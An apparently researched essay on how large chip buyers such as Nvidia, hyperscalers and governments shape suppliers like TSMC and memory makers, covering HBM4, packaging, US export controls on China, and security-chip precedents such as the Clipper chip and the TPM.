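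Hyperscalers now have about the same share of Nvidia's data-centre sales as the US government had of integrated circuit shipments in 1966. They are also competing with one another for the same chips. Most of the recent growth has come from other buyers, who accounted for $31.4 billion of the $56.4 billion that Nvidia added in the year to October 2026. The boundary between the two groups is a little arbitrary. In mid-2026 Nvidia moved one company into the hyperscale group because its business had changed, and revised the earlier figures to match.

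### Direct and final customers

Nvidia's accounts do not show how much each company buys. Nvidia divides its customers into direct customers, who buy from it, and indirect customers, who get its products through someone else. Direct customers include cloud companies and AI developers, but also distributors and server manufacturers. If Microsoft orders servers from Foxconn, and Foxconn buys the accelerators, Nvidia counts Foxconn as the direct customer.

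Three direct customers accounted for 44 percent of Nvidia's revenue (16, 15 and 13 percent) in the first half of its fiscal 2027, which began in late January 2026. These customers may be assemblers rather than the companies that use the chips. One assembler may build for several cloud companies, and one cloud company may use several assemblers, so the largest final user's share could be larger or smaller than 16 percent.

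The customers' shares of revenue are also unstable. Companies normally have to disclose any customer that provides 10 percent or more of revenue, and in the second quarter only one reached that level, at 16 percent. At least two of the three large customers of the half-year must therefore have fallen below 10 percent in the second quarter. The half-year figures imply that one of those two provided about a fifth or more of first-quarter revenue. Swings of this size are easier to explain by assemblers alternating in placing large orders than by a sudden drop in demand from cloud companies.

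Customers headquartered in Taiwan, home to many server assemblers, accounted for 28 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026. They bought $27.0 billion of its products, up from $8.9 billion a year earlier and far more than Taiwan's own data centres could plausibly use.

Two unnamed direct customers reached 23 and 16 percent of Nvidia's quarterly revenue in 2025. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that such concentration was a significant risk to Nvidia, but that the customers' large amounts of cash reduced it. That may be true of the chips' final users, but if the two direct customers were assemblers, their own cash would be weak evidence that demand would last.

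### The customers of TSMC and the memory makers

Nvidia is in turn TSMC's largest customer. It paid TSMC NT$726.9 billion in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, and its share of TSMC's revenue rose from 12 to 19 percent, according to Asia Business Daily. TSMC identifies this customer only as "client A" in its accounts, as SemiWiki notes, but Jensen Huang had already said that Nvidia was TSMC's top customer. "Client B", presumably Apple, paid about NT$645 billion, or 17 percent of TSMC's revenue.

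The sum of squared market shares, the index Akimitsu used for suppliers, allows a rough comparison of concentration among TSMC's customers and among contract chipmakers. If none of TSMC's other customers reached 10 percent, its customers score between 650 and 1,270. TSMC had 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to the estimate in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which alone gives the suppliers a score of more than 5,200. Nvidia is a very important customer, but TSMC had 533 others in 2025, and it says this diversity helps keep its factories full when demand in one market falls.

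Memory makers depend on Nvidia to very different degrees. Nvidia provides nearly a fifth of SK hynix's revenue, according to a Financial Times report cited in Business Quarter's *Chipmakers seek to reduce Nvidia dependence* (2026). *SK hynix adds second major customer as Nvidia misses Samsung's top five* (Wang, 2026) reports that a second customer passed 10 percent of SK hynix's revenue in the first half of 2026. Nvidia was not among the five largest customers of Samsung, which also sells phones and appliances.

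### Faster memory

High-bandwidth memory is the clearest case of a named buyer changing both a date and a specification. In November 2024 Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK hynix's parent group, said that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had asked for the next generation, HBM4, six months ahead of schedule. SK hynix sent out its first HBM4 samples in March 2025.

Each HBM stack consists of several memory chips on top of a base die, a chip that passes data between the memory and the accelerator. The stack's speed is the number of data connections multiplied by the rate of each. The industry's standards body, JEDEC, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025. It doubled the connections to 2,048 and set a rate of up to 8 billion bits a second, so one stack can deliver

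2,048 × 8 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2.05 trillion bytes a second

Nvidia's first design for its Rubin accelerator, announced in March 2025, stayed well within this standard. Its eight memory stacks had a combined speed of 13 trillion bytes a second, which requires about 6.3 billion bits a second from each connection. Three months later AMD announced a competing accelerator with a memory speed of 19.6 trillion bytes a second. In September 2025 SK hynix announced that its HBM4 ran at more than 10 billion bits a second per connection. By January 2026 Nvidia had raised Rubin's combined speed to 22 trillion bytes a second, which requires 10.7 billion bits a second per connection, a third more than the standard allowed.

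Memory makers were going to develop HBM4 anyway, and its wider connection came from a standard that they and many customers had agreed on. Nvidia got them to develop it sooner and to transfer data faster over each wire. It could play three possible suppliers off against one another, which it cannot do in advanced logic or packaging. Although Samsung sold little to Nvidia, it was just as willing to comply, because it had fallen behind SK hynix in the previous generation and badly wanted to win Nvidia's orders back.

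In future, customers can have the most say over the base die. Memory makers used to build it with their own memory processes, which are poor at logic. For HBM4, SK hynix agreed in April 2024 to have TSMC make it, and Samsung turned to its own foundry. A base die made with a logic process has room for circuits that a particular customer wants, such as ones that take over some of the accelerator's work in controlling the memory. Memory makers have planned such custom dies for the version after HBM4. DRAM was so competitive in the 1970s because every maker sold the same part, and custom dies would reverse that. A stack designed for one customer is difficult to sell to another, so the memory maker has good reason to ask for a firm order before starting work.

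### Bigger packages and optical links

An HBM stack has too many connections for an ordinary circuit board. TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) packaging instead places the logic and memory side by side on an interposer, a layer with very fine wiring. TSMC developed it for other customers around 2011, long before AI developers needed it. Demand from accelerator designers has since led to much larger CoWoS packages.

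A lithography machine can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) at once. Nvidia's single chips reached that limit, so its 2024 Blackwell accelerator joins two large chips and eight memory stacks in one package. Such designs need a large interposer, the layer that connects the chips, which TSMC makes by joining several exposures or embedding small wiring chips in a larger layer. In April 2025 it announced plans to offer interposers 9.5 times the exposure limit in 2027, about 8,150 square millimetres, with space for 12 or more memory stacks. Large packages bend as they heat up because their materials expand by different amounts, and much of the research aims to prevent this.

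The customers' influence here is strong but not very specific. They designed products that would not fit on TSMC's existing interposer and ordered enough of them to make a larger one worth developing, without needing to tell TSMC how to build it. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, judges that packaging and the links between chips have become as important to chip designers as the speed of the arithmetic.

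At current speeds, copper cables between accelerators work over only a metre or two, so longer links need optical fibre, and converting signals to light takes power. In March 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with the optical parts inside the chip's package, which shortens the electrical path and, by Nvidia's own figures, cuts the power for these links by a factor of 3.5. TSMC manufactures the optical engine. Broadcom had already sold such switches, so Nvidia was adopting an approach that suppliers had been working on for years.

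Google developed its own optical switch. Tiny mirrors steer light from one fibre to another without converting the signals to electricity, so Google can rearrange the connections among thousands of TPUs or route around a broken one. Google was using the switches by 2020 with its fourth-generation TPU, in a system that linked 4,096 chips. In 2023 it reported that the optical parts made up less than 5 percent of the system's cost and less than 3 percent of its power.

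### Buyers' own accelerators

By 2026 all the largest American buyers had followed Google into designing chips. Their choices reflect the programs that each of them runs:

| Buyer | Chip | Announced | Choice made for the buyer's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Second MTIA | April 2024 | Cheap low-power DRAM in place of HBM, for recommending posts and advertisements |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | December 2024 | Up to 144 chips working as one system |
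| Google | Ironwood (seventh TPU) | April 2025 | Up to 9,216 chips linked together |
| OpenAI | Accelerator with Broadcom | October 2025 | Design based on its own models |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | January 2026 | 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic for running finished models |

Meta's chip is the clearest example. Recommendation programs look up small items in enormous tables, so they need a lot of memory but not the speed of HBM. Chip companies trying to sell to everyone who trained language models had little reason to build an accelerator without HBM.

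AI developers that own no data centres have also had some influence on these designs. Anthropic agreed in November 2024 to work with Amazon's engineers on future Trainium chips, and in October 2025 it arranged to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. OpenAI advised AMD on the accelerators AMD planned for 2026. By the standard that Mowery and Rosenberg's criticism suggests, such advice is weak evidence of influence, because neither AMD nor Amazon has publicly shown which circuit would have been different without it.

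Buyers that design their own chips still depend on TSMC, and most of them also need HBM and CoWoS. The hyperscalers still buy from Nvidia too. Blackwood lists Google and Microsoft among the first five companies to run Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks. Custom chips give the hyperscalers a stronger negotiating position with Nvidia and an alternative when Nvidia's chips are in short supply.

### What the shortage does to buyers' power

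TSMC (2026) reports that it shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, up 16 percent from 12.9 million in 2024. Nvidia's payments more than doubled in the same year. Some of the extra money went on costlier processes and packaging, but Nvidia must also have taken a larger share of the advanced capacity. Apple, whose orders had once persuaded TSMC to build a factory in 11 months, now had to compete for space. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* gives TSMC's gross margin in the last quarter of 2025 as 62.3 percent, 2.8 points higher than in the previous quarter. This rise suggests that TSMC's big customers could not dictate terms, since that should have pushed its margin down.

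Nvidia has little reason to fight TSMC over price. TSMC received about $23.2 billion from Nvidia in 2025, while Nvidia's revenue was $215.9 billion in a fiscal year covering almost the same months. A 10 percent rise in all of TSMC's prices would cost Nvidia about 1 percent of its revenue. But every $11 of wafers and packaging that Nvidia fails to get could cost it $100 in sales. A buyer that loses so much more from short supply than from higher prices will accept a foundry's price rise and ask for more capacity.

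Nvidia is also willing to commit to purchases years ahead. Its supply commitments grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and, according to secwatch.observer's summary, $390 billion in October. Nvidia spent about $29 billion in the October quarter on making what it sold. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years, though the period will be shorter if sales keep growing. Nvidia says the commitments are mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities, for both current and future designs, and that nearly all of the July total falls due by early 2029. It can cancel or reschedule some of them before placing firm orders. Memory alone made up $160 billion in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

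Purchase commitments this large help suppliers justify new factories and the related engineering. They also reduce Nvidia's freedom to leave a supplier, which is usually the source of a buyer's power. A memory maker that has already sold its next three years of output does not need to offer anything extra to keep the order.

Higher costs had begun to affect Nvidia by late 2026. It told investors to expect a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent in the next quarter, down from 74.8 percent. On its forecast revenue of $130 billion, the drop would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion. In *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) links rising costs to a new pricing strategy for the following fiscal year, so customers may pay some of the increase. More complicated products could also account for part of the lower margin, since a Vera Rubin rack includes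 many parts that Nvidia has to buy from suppliers.

Business Quarter reports that TSMC and SK hynix, which both supply Nvidia, want to reduce their dependence on it. In a shortage, they can do this by giving the next available capacity to other customers.

### Who pays in advance

In earlier periods, buyers who wanted new technology sometimes paid their suppliers in advance. AI developers have promised enormous sums, but much of the money depends on future sales or outside funding. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments for future purchases at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, while OpenAI expected its sales to reach an annual rate of a little over $20 billion by the end of 2025. OpenAI could meet these commitments only if its sales grew very fast or investors and lenders supplied the difference.

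Nvidia now supplies some of that support itself. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for data centres in Ohio that OpenAI will rent for 20 years. The guarantees take effect as each of nine phases is completed, starting in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, and end if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions, so OpenAI will have to install most of the accelerators it designed with Broadcom somewhere else.

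Nvidia has also helped smaller cloud companies that buy its equipment, by promising to rent the computing power from them if they cannot find better-paying customers. These promises came to $36 billion in July 2026, typically spread over six years. Nvidia had also invested $99 billion in the shares of other companies, including AI developers. Some of the growth in sales outside the hyperscalers therefore depends on Nvidia's own financial backing. The rental promises are too small to explain much of that growth, since they come to about $6 billion a year and sales to this group were $47.5 billion in a single quarter. The share purchases could explain more of it.

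Nvidia received $15.6 billion in advance payments from customers in the first half of fiscal 2027, equal to about 9 percent of its revenue, but it also gave some customers with good credit up to a year to pay.

OpenAI accepted an exclusive site from Nvidia, but AMD, which has far fewer AI customers, had to offer better terms. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators over several years. In return, AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million shares, around a tenth of the company, for one cent each, in stages that depend on how much OpenAI installs and on AMD's share price. IBM had paid $250 million for a similar stake in Intel in 1982. AMD accepted such a low price because it needed a well-known customer to show that its chips were a serious alternative to Nvidia's.

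### Intel's 14A process

A customer would have the most influence over a supplier that could not continue without its order. Intel seemed to be in this position in July 2025, when it warned investors that it might pause or abandon 14A, the manufacturing process due to follow its 18A, unless it won a significant outside customer. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees that investment in 14A would depend on confirmed customer commitments. Intel had always developed new processes for its own processors first. Sales of those processors no longer covered the cost, the problem Thompson and Spanuth described, so Intel was asking other chip designers to share that cost.

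A year later, in July 2026, Intel committed to volume production on 14A in 2028. The best-known evidence of customer demand came after that decision or concerned something other than 14A. Intel gained its first outside customer for 18A, the older process, in November 2026. At most, this showed that an outside company was willing to trust Intel's factories.

Intel's agreement with Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a very large chip factory, is closer to what Tan had asked for. The factory would supply companies including Tesla and SpaceX, which want chips for cars, robots and AI. A partner that large could fill a production line. But Terafab is a plan to build capacity, and its value to 14A depends on how many wafers Musk's companies eventually order and which process they choose.

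Intel's finances had also changed. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded, and the Japanese investor SoftBank put in $2 billion. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion that September. None of these deals required the investor to buy chips made on 14A, but they made it less urgent for Intel to save money by abandoning the process. The government also had an interest in keeping such processes alive, since its stake was in the only American company developing them.

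The shortage also made future orders for Intel's 14A process more likely. In mid-2025, a chip designer had to weigh the risk of using Intel against using an established supplier in Taiwan. By mid-2026, the alternative to Intel was often to wait for TSMC. Intel could act on the prospect of orders before anyone had signed for a large volume, much as Texas Instruments did in 1958.

The dates suggest that Intel made its decision because its finances had improved and it expected orders, rather than because of any single order. Private commitments from customers may still have been decisive, since chip designers rarely reveal their choice of foundry two years before production. The 2025 warning had put customers in an unusually strong bargaining position. Any of the hyperscalers could have afforded to underwrite a large part of 14A and ask for something in return, but the first to come publicly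 to Intel's aid were a government, an investment company and a competitor.

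## Export controls and Chinese state purchasing, 2019–2026

Chipmakers rarely lose a large customer suddenly, so the influence of chip buyers is hard to measure. TSMC did lose one in 2020, when the US government stopped it from making chips for Huawei, its second-largest customer. The US later limited which AI accelerators Chinese companies could buy, and from 2025 the Chinese government discouraged them from buying some that the US still allowed. TSMC and Nvidia lost large customers, while Chinese chipmakers gained customers they had not managed to win on their own.

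### Huawei loses TSMC

Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment, designed its own processors and had TSMC manufacture them. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to sell to it, but TSMC could still supply it from Taiwan. In May 2020 the department ended this by requiring foreign factories to get a licence too if they used American equipment to make chips to Huawei's designs (SiliconANGLE, 2020). TSMC stopped processing new orders from Huawei on 15 May (Frumusanu, 2020, *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*) and ended shipments four months later.

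PhoneArena's *U.S. could stop TSMC from shipping Huawei's 5G modem chips* puts Huawei's payments to TSMC in 2019 at $5.1 billion, up 80 percent from 2018, compared with Apple's $8.2 billion. Huawei's payments made up about 15 percent of TSMC's revenue that year.

TSMC quickly replaced Huawei's business. In 2021, the first full year without Huawei, TSMC's revenue rose by more than 18 percent. A worldwide chip shortage had begun, and because TSMC's processes are standard, other designers could use the capacity that Huawei left. Caixin Global (2020) reported that TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2020 was 28.9 percent higher than a year earlier, but that is weak evidence, since Huawei had good reason to stock up before the deadline.

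Huawei could not easily replace TSMC. Its newest phone processor in 2020, the Kirin 9000, used TSMC's 5 nm process. China's leading foundry, the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), was generations behind. According to Fortune (2020), SMIC's revenue in 2019 was about $3 billion, less than half the $7 billion that TSMC earned in mainland China alone. Evidently, most Chinese chip designers that could choose their foundry had not chosen SMIC.

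### The limits of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted accelerator sales to all of China. A chip needed a licence if it reached limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. The arithmetic limit was 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's A100 did 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. The connection limit was 600 billion bytes a second, the same as the speed of the A100's links.

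A company could comply by reducing either property, and Nvidia reduced the speed of the links. The A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and the newer H100 for China, had links that carried 400 billion bytes a second. The H800 could still do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 16,000, more than three times the arithmetic limit.

Slow links between chips matter most in training, when thousands of chips repeatedly exchange results. But programmers can hide some of the delay by having the chips calculate while data is in transit. Within about two years of the restriction, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on a few thousand H800s, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) credits such software optimisations with making up for the lost speed.

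The US government dropped the test of link speed in October 2023 and added one of performance density, which is the arithmetic score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that buyers could otherwise combine many small chips to match a restricted one. A quarter of an H100, for example, would score about 4,000 and pass the old test, but four of them would equal the original. Dividing a chip into quarters does not change its density, which for the H100 is about 20. The new limits for data-centre chips were:

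| Requirement for sale to China | Arithmetic score | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, normally refused | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence, normally refused | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to the US government | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Advance notice to the US government | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

### What Nvidia cut from the H20

Nvidia had samples of three new chips for China within weeks. The most important was the H20, an H100 with many of its arithmetic units disabled. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the notice rules tighten. Dividing that score by the H100's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2.

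| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second (trillion) | about 1,000 | 148 |
| Memory (billion bytes) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory speed (trillion bytes a second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Links to other chips (billion bytes a second) | 900 | 900 |

To make the H20, Nvidia removed about 85 percent of the H100's arithmetic capacity but kept the fast links and improved the memory. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) estimates that the H20 runs language models more than 20 percent faster than the H100.

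A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip reads the model's weights from memory. By a rough calculation, reading 70 billion bytes of weights takes 20.9 milliseconds on an H100 and 17.5 on an H20, so the H20 is 19 percent faster for a single request. The advantage disappears when the chip processes many requests together, because it then uses each weight many times per reading and has more arithmetic to do. With 16-bit weights, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous requests, although this estimate ignores the memory that each request needs for its own text. In training, which depends much more on arithmetic, the H100 can be nearly seven times as fast.

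The 2023 limits therefore restricted training far more than the use of finished models. Washington later restricted exports of HBM to China in 2024 and required a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia then planned a chip with ordinary graphics memory in place of HBM, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

The export limits worked much like a customer's specification, and Nvidia met them precisely. But it did so mostly by disabling parts of chips it had already developed, so the versions for China required little new research.

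### China turns down permitted chips

In August 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. China's government, by then a reluctant customer, raised security concerns about the H20 and, in the Congressional Research Service's words, "effectively blacklisted" another Nvidia chip designed for China.

China next restricted chip purchases by state-funded data centres. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) carries a Reuters report that new projects with any state money could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. TechInformed cites a Reuters count of more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data-centre projects since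 2021. Only part of that money went on chips, but it made the state a very large customer.

Private companies face a looser rule. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) reports that they must get approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that Washington permits. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Beijing was by then encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, and that sales stalled. Chinese policy was now limiting demand for Nvidia's chips, on top of earlier US limits on supply.

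Nvidia's revenue forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. Jensen Huang has estimated that the market Nvidia gave up is worth $50 billion. Yet the company's total revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply.

Some critics of the controls expected the loss of Chinese sales to harm American research by reducing the revenue that funds it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites such a warning from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, along with the center's later study of thirty firms, which found no harm to innovation. Nvidia's results are consistent with the study, but they come from an extraordinary boom. Losing a customer of that size would do more harm to a supplier with idle factories.

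### Huawei's accelerators

Market researchers at IDC counted accelerator shipments in China for the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the main results:

| Supplier | Share of shipments | Accelerators shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
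| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |

The last four quantities are estimates from the shares. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips, or 44 percent, from a year earlier. Huawei's rose from just over 300,000, an increase equal to about half of Nvidia's decline. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers in the count shipped more than before.

Nvidia's 34 percent share is surprisingly high for a company that had trouble selling in China. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not break the figure down by product or say whether it included Nvidia's most advanced chips. The brokerage Bernstein had predicted that Nvidia's share would fall to about 8 percent for the whole of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in the first half, out of a market of about 2 million. Even if it shipped none after June, its share for the year would fall to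 8 percent only if the market reached 8.5 million chips. Either Bernstein's forecast was too low or Bernstein and IDC measure the market differently.

Unit counts also exaggerate how far Huawei has caught up. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart 2026) estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C runs language models at 60 to 70 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Analysts told ABC News that the newer Ascend 950 was by some measures roughly comparable to the H200. That would be a large improvement, though Nvidia has since released two newer generations. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li 2026) similarly distinguishes between how many Chinese chips are in use and which chips do the most demanding work.

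### SMIC and Chinese memory

Manufacturing has improved more slowly than chip design. SMIC made Huawei's 2023 Ascend 910B on its 7 nm process, and in September 2026 Hart still listed the 910C as a 7 nm chip. SMIC has introduced a denser process for Huawei's phone processors, but by late 2025 it had not matched the 5 nm process that TSMC used for Huawei in 2020.

The main obstacle is lithography. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it has to make fine patterns using several exposures on older machines. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so a factory gets fewer good chips from the same equipment.

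Some of Huawei's growth may not reflect Chinese manufacturing. According to Fortune (2024), TSMC discovered in October 2024 that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei, although Huawei denied wrongdoing. Shipments of Ascend accelerators are therefore an unreliable measure of what SMIC can produce.

HBM is China's other weak point. In early 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* reported that Chinese memory makers were at HBM2 and planned to ship HBM3 that year, while SK hynix and Samsung were moving to HBM4. Huawei has announced HBM of its own design for the Ascend 950. CXMT, the leading Chinese HBM developer, was still not on the Entity List in September 2025 and could buy American equipment, so the controls had not completely cut off Chinese HBM research either.

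### Did the controls speed up Chinese research?

One view is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed home market, and with it the money and practice to improve. Another is that China was already determined to make its own chips, so the controls mainly slowed it down by denying it equipment.

In 2014, before the export controls, China's government set out to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. SMIC obtained $2.5 billion of state funding in May 2020, the same month as the Huawei rule, so the funding was almost certainly not a response to it. Huawei was already designing AI chips while TSMC could still make them. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) finds that, across all technologies, the share of the science behind Chinese patents that came from China rose from 1 percent in 2000 to 26 percent in 2025, passing the American share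 in 2021.

Several years of official policy had not persuaded Chinese companies to buy Chinese accelerators. Huang says that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. He is an interested party, but his estimate fits SMIC's small sales in 2019. Chinese companies began buying domestic accelerators in large numbers only after they could no longer count on getting foreign ones. By November 2023, two years before the order on state-funded data centres, several of China's large cloud companies were buying the Ascend 910B. US officials had noticed a similar effect on Huawei earlier. In Silicon Republic's *TSMC cuts off chip orders from Huawei due to new US restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross complains that Huawei had stepped up its "indigenisation effort" after the 2019 listing.

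Orders help research most when a supplier can fill them. An analyst told ABC News in June 2026 that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. Another purchase guarantee would do little to increase output in the short run, because chipmakers were short of advanced manufacturing capacity and memory rather than customers. This supports the claim in *Export Control Loopholes* (McGuire, 2025) that the controls on equipment and advanced chips are among the most powerful tools the United States has. McGuire helped develop the controls.

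The controls probably helped Chinese research on accelerator design, which needs paying customers and can use an existing factory, but hindered research on manufacturing, where lost access to machines mattered more than extra sales. The effect on Chinese research as a whole is harder to judge. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technologies that US restrictions affected with others, before and after the restrictions. Chinese patent applications in the United States fell by 9 to 40 percent relative to applications at the European and international patent offices. The study suggests that Chinese companies had less reason to innovate for a shrinking American market, but they may simply have stopped filing there.

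Equipment could provide a better test, because Chinese toolmakers received state support both for machines that the United States restricted and for machines that SMIC could still import. If the controls sped up research, Chinese toolmakers should have progressed fastest in the restricted types, soon after each rule took effect, and SMIC should be using their machines in its advanced production lines. If the loss of foreign machines had the stronger effect, those lines should show low yields and long delays compared with SMIC's progress before 2020. SMIC does not publish yields for individual processes, and stockpiled foreign machines would hide some of the damage for several years.

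Accelerator sales could show how much domestic demand for Chinese chips depends on government orders. If Beijing let private companies buy Nvidia's H200s freely and they kept choosing Huawei, it would mean either that Chinese chips had become competitive or that buyers still feared another American ban. If they returned to Nvidia, it would mean that demand for Chinese chips depended largely on Beijing's restrictions.

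## When buyers asked for security features in chips, 1993–2026

Chip buyers have mostly asked for speed, density or low power, which also make a chip easier to sell to other customers. A few have instead asked for chips that protect secret data, allow others to verify what software is running, or are made in a secure factory. These requirements add cost, and some limit what the buyer can do with the chip. They are the closest precedents for chips that would let someone oversee how owners use them.

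### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that encrypted calls when plugged in between a telephone and its handset. US officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up a different encryption system, and the government promised to make substantial purchases from AT&T if it switched to it. BRG's *Nervous System* adds that the director of the FBI called AT&T's chief executive to ask for the change. AT&T agreed on the condition that the new system became a national standard.

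The system relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the user's key. At the start of each call, the two Clipper phones established a shared secret key. Each chip encrypted speech with that key and also sent a copy of it, encrypted with a second key unique to the chip. Two federal agencies each held half of every chip's unique key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves, decrypt the key for the call and listen. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes the aim as giving people strong encryption while preserving the government's access to their conversations.

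AT&T had a Clipper model on sale in 1993, so the prospect of government orders got a new chip into production quickly. But according to Crypto Museum, AT&T's device was the only telephone encryptor ever based on Clipper. The wiki article *Clipper Chip* puts production at a few thousand units, delivered to US agencies. The government therefore bought nearly all the Clipper phones, though it was only a tiny part of the telephone market.

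Private customers had better options than Clipper. Programmers released strong encryption software, including PGPfone and Nautilus, partly in response to it. According to Crypto Museum, AT&T also sold versions of the phone without the chip, and a later Clipper version could make encrypted calls to them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, disclosed a serious flaw in the escrow system. The government adopted the system as a voluntary federal standard the same year.

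*A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four explanations that scholars have given for the failure of key escrow: growing public knowledge of cryptography, court challenges, disagreement between Congress and the White House, and companies' fear of losing sales abroad. It finds that earlier studies did little to establish how much each mattered. If Congress was decisive, Clipper is weaker evidence of buyers' power. But private customers had shown almost no interest in the phones in the three or so years they were on sale before members of Congress introduced the SAFE bill, their main attempt to protect the sale of strong encryption.

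### The Trusted Platform Module

The computer industry developed the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most PCs. Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft hold the copyright on one of its early specifications, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance's *Trusted Platform Module Protection Profile* (2002).

A TPM keeps a record of the software that a computer starts. Before each program hands control to the next, it computes the next program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The TPM then updates a register:

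P(new) = H(P(old) ‖ m)

Here m is the new fingerprint, P is the value in the register, ‖ means joining two values end to end, and H is the hash function. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program can't erase the evidence that it ran. The TPM can sign the register's value with a key that never leaves the chip, which lets another computer check which software the PC started. This process is called attestation. The TPM doesn't stop the PC from running altered software, but it can hold the key to an encrypted disk and release that key only if the register has the expected value.

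The US Army was an early buyer to require a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), in its computers. Gerber (2006), in *Army to require built-in security*, reports that the Army's computer-purchasing office had already included the requirement in its March 2006 order, and that the chip would work with security features in Microsoft's forthcoming Windows Vista. The Department of Defense followed with *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007), a memo that required a TPM in all new computers, from servers to handheld organisers, "where such technology is available", and a written justification for any exception.

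A month after the memo, Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive* (2007) reported that manufacturers were already building the chip into virtually all the computers they sold to companies and governments. The Pentagon was also too small a customer to have caused this alone. Even a million PCs a year would have been less than 0.4 percent of the roughly 270 million sold worldwide in 2007. The Trusted Computing Group's *Enterprise Security* reported that large companies were asking for the same thing, though the group publishes the TPM standard and had an interest in showing demand.

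The Pentagon's rule did cause problems for suppliers that left the chip out. In December 2007 a government buyer asked on an Apple mailing list whether the MacBook Pro had a TPM, because security staff had blocked the purchase until someone could prove that it did. The buyer had read that Apple first included the chip and then removed it. Schroeder (2007), in *Trusted Platform Module info requested*, replied by asking what good a TPM was if nobody used it.

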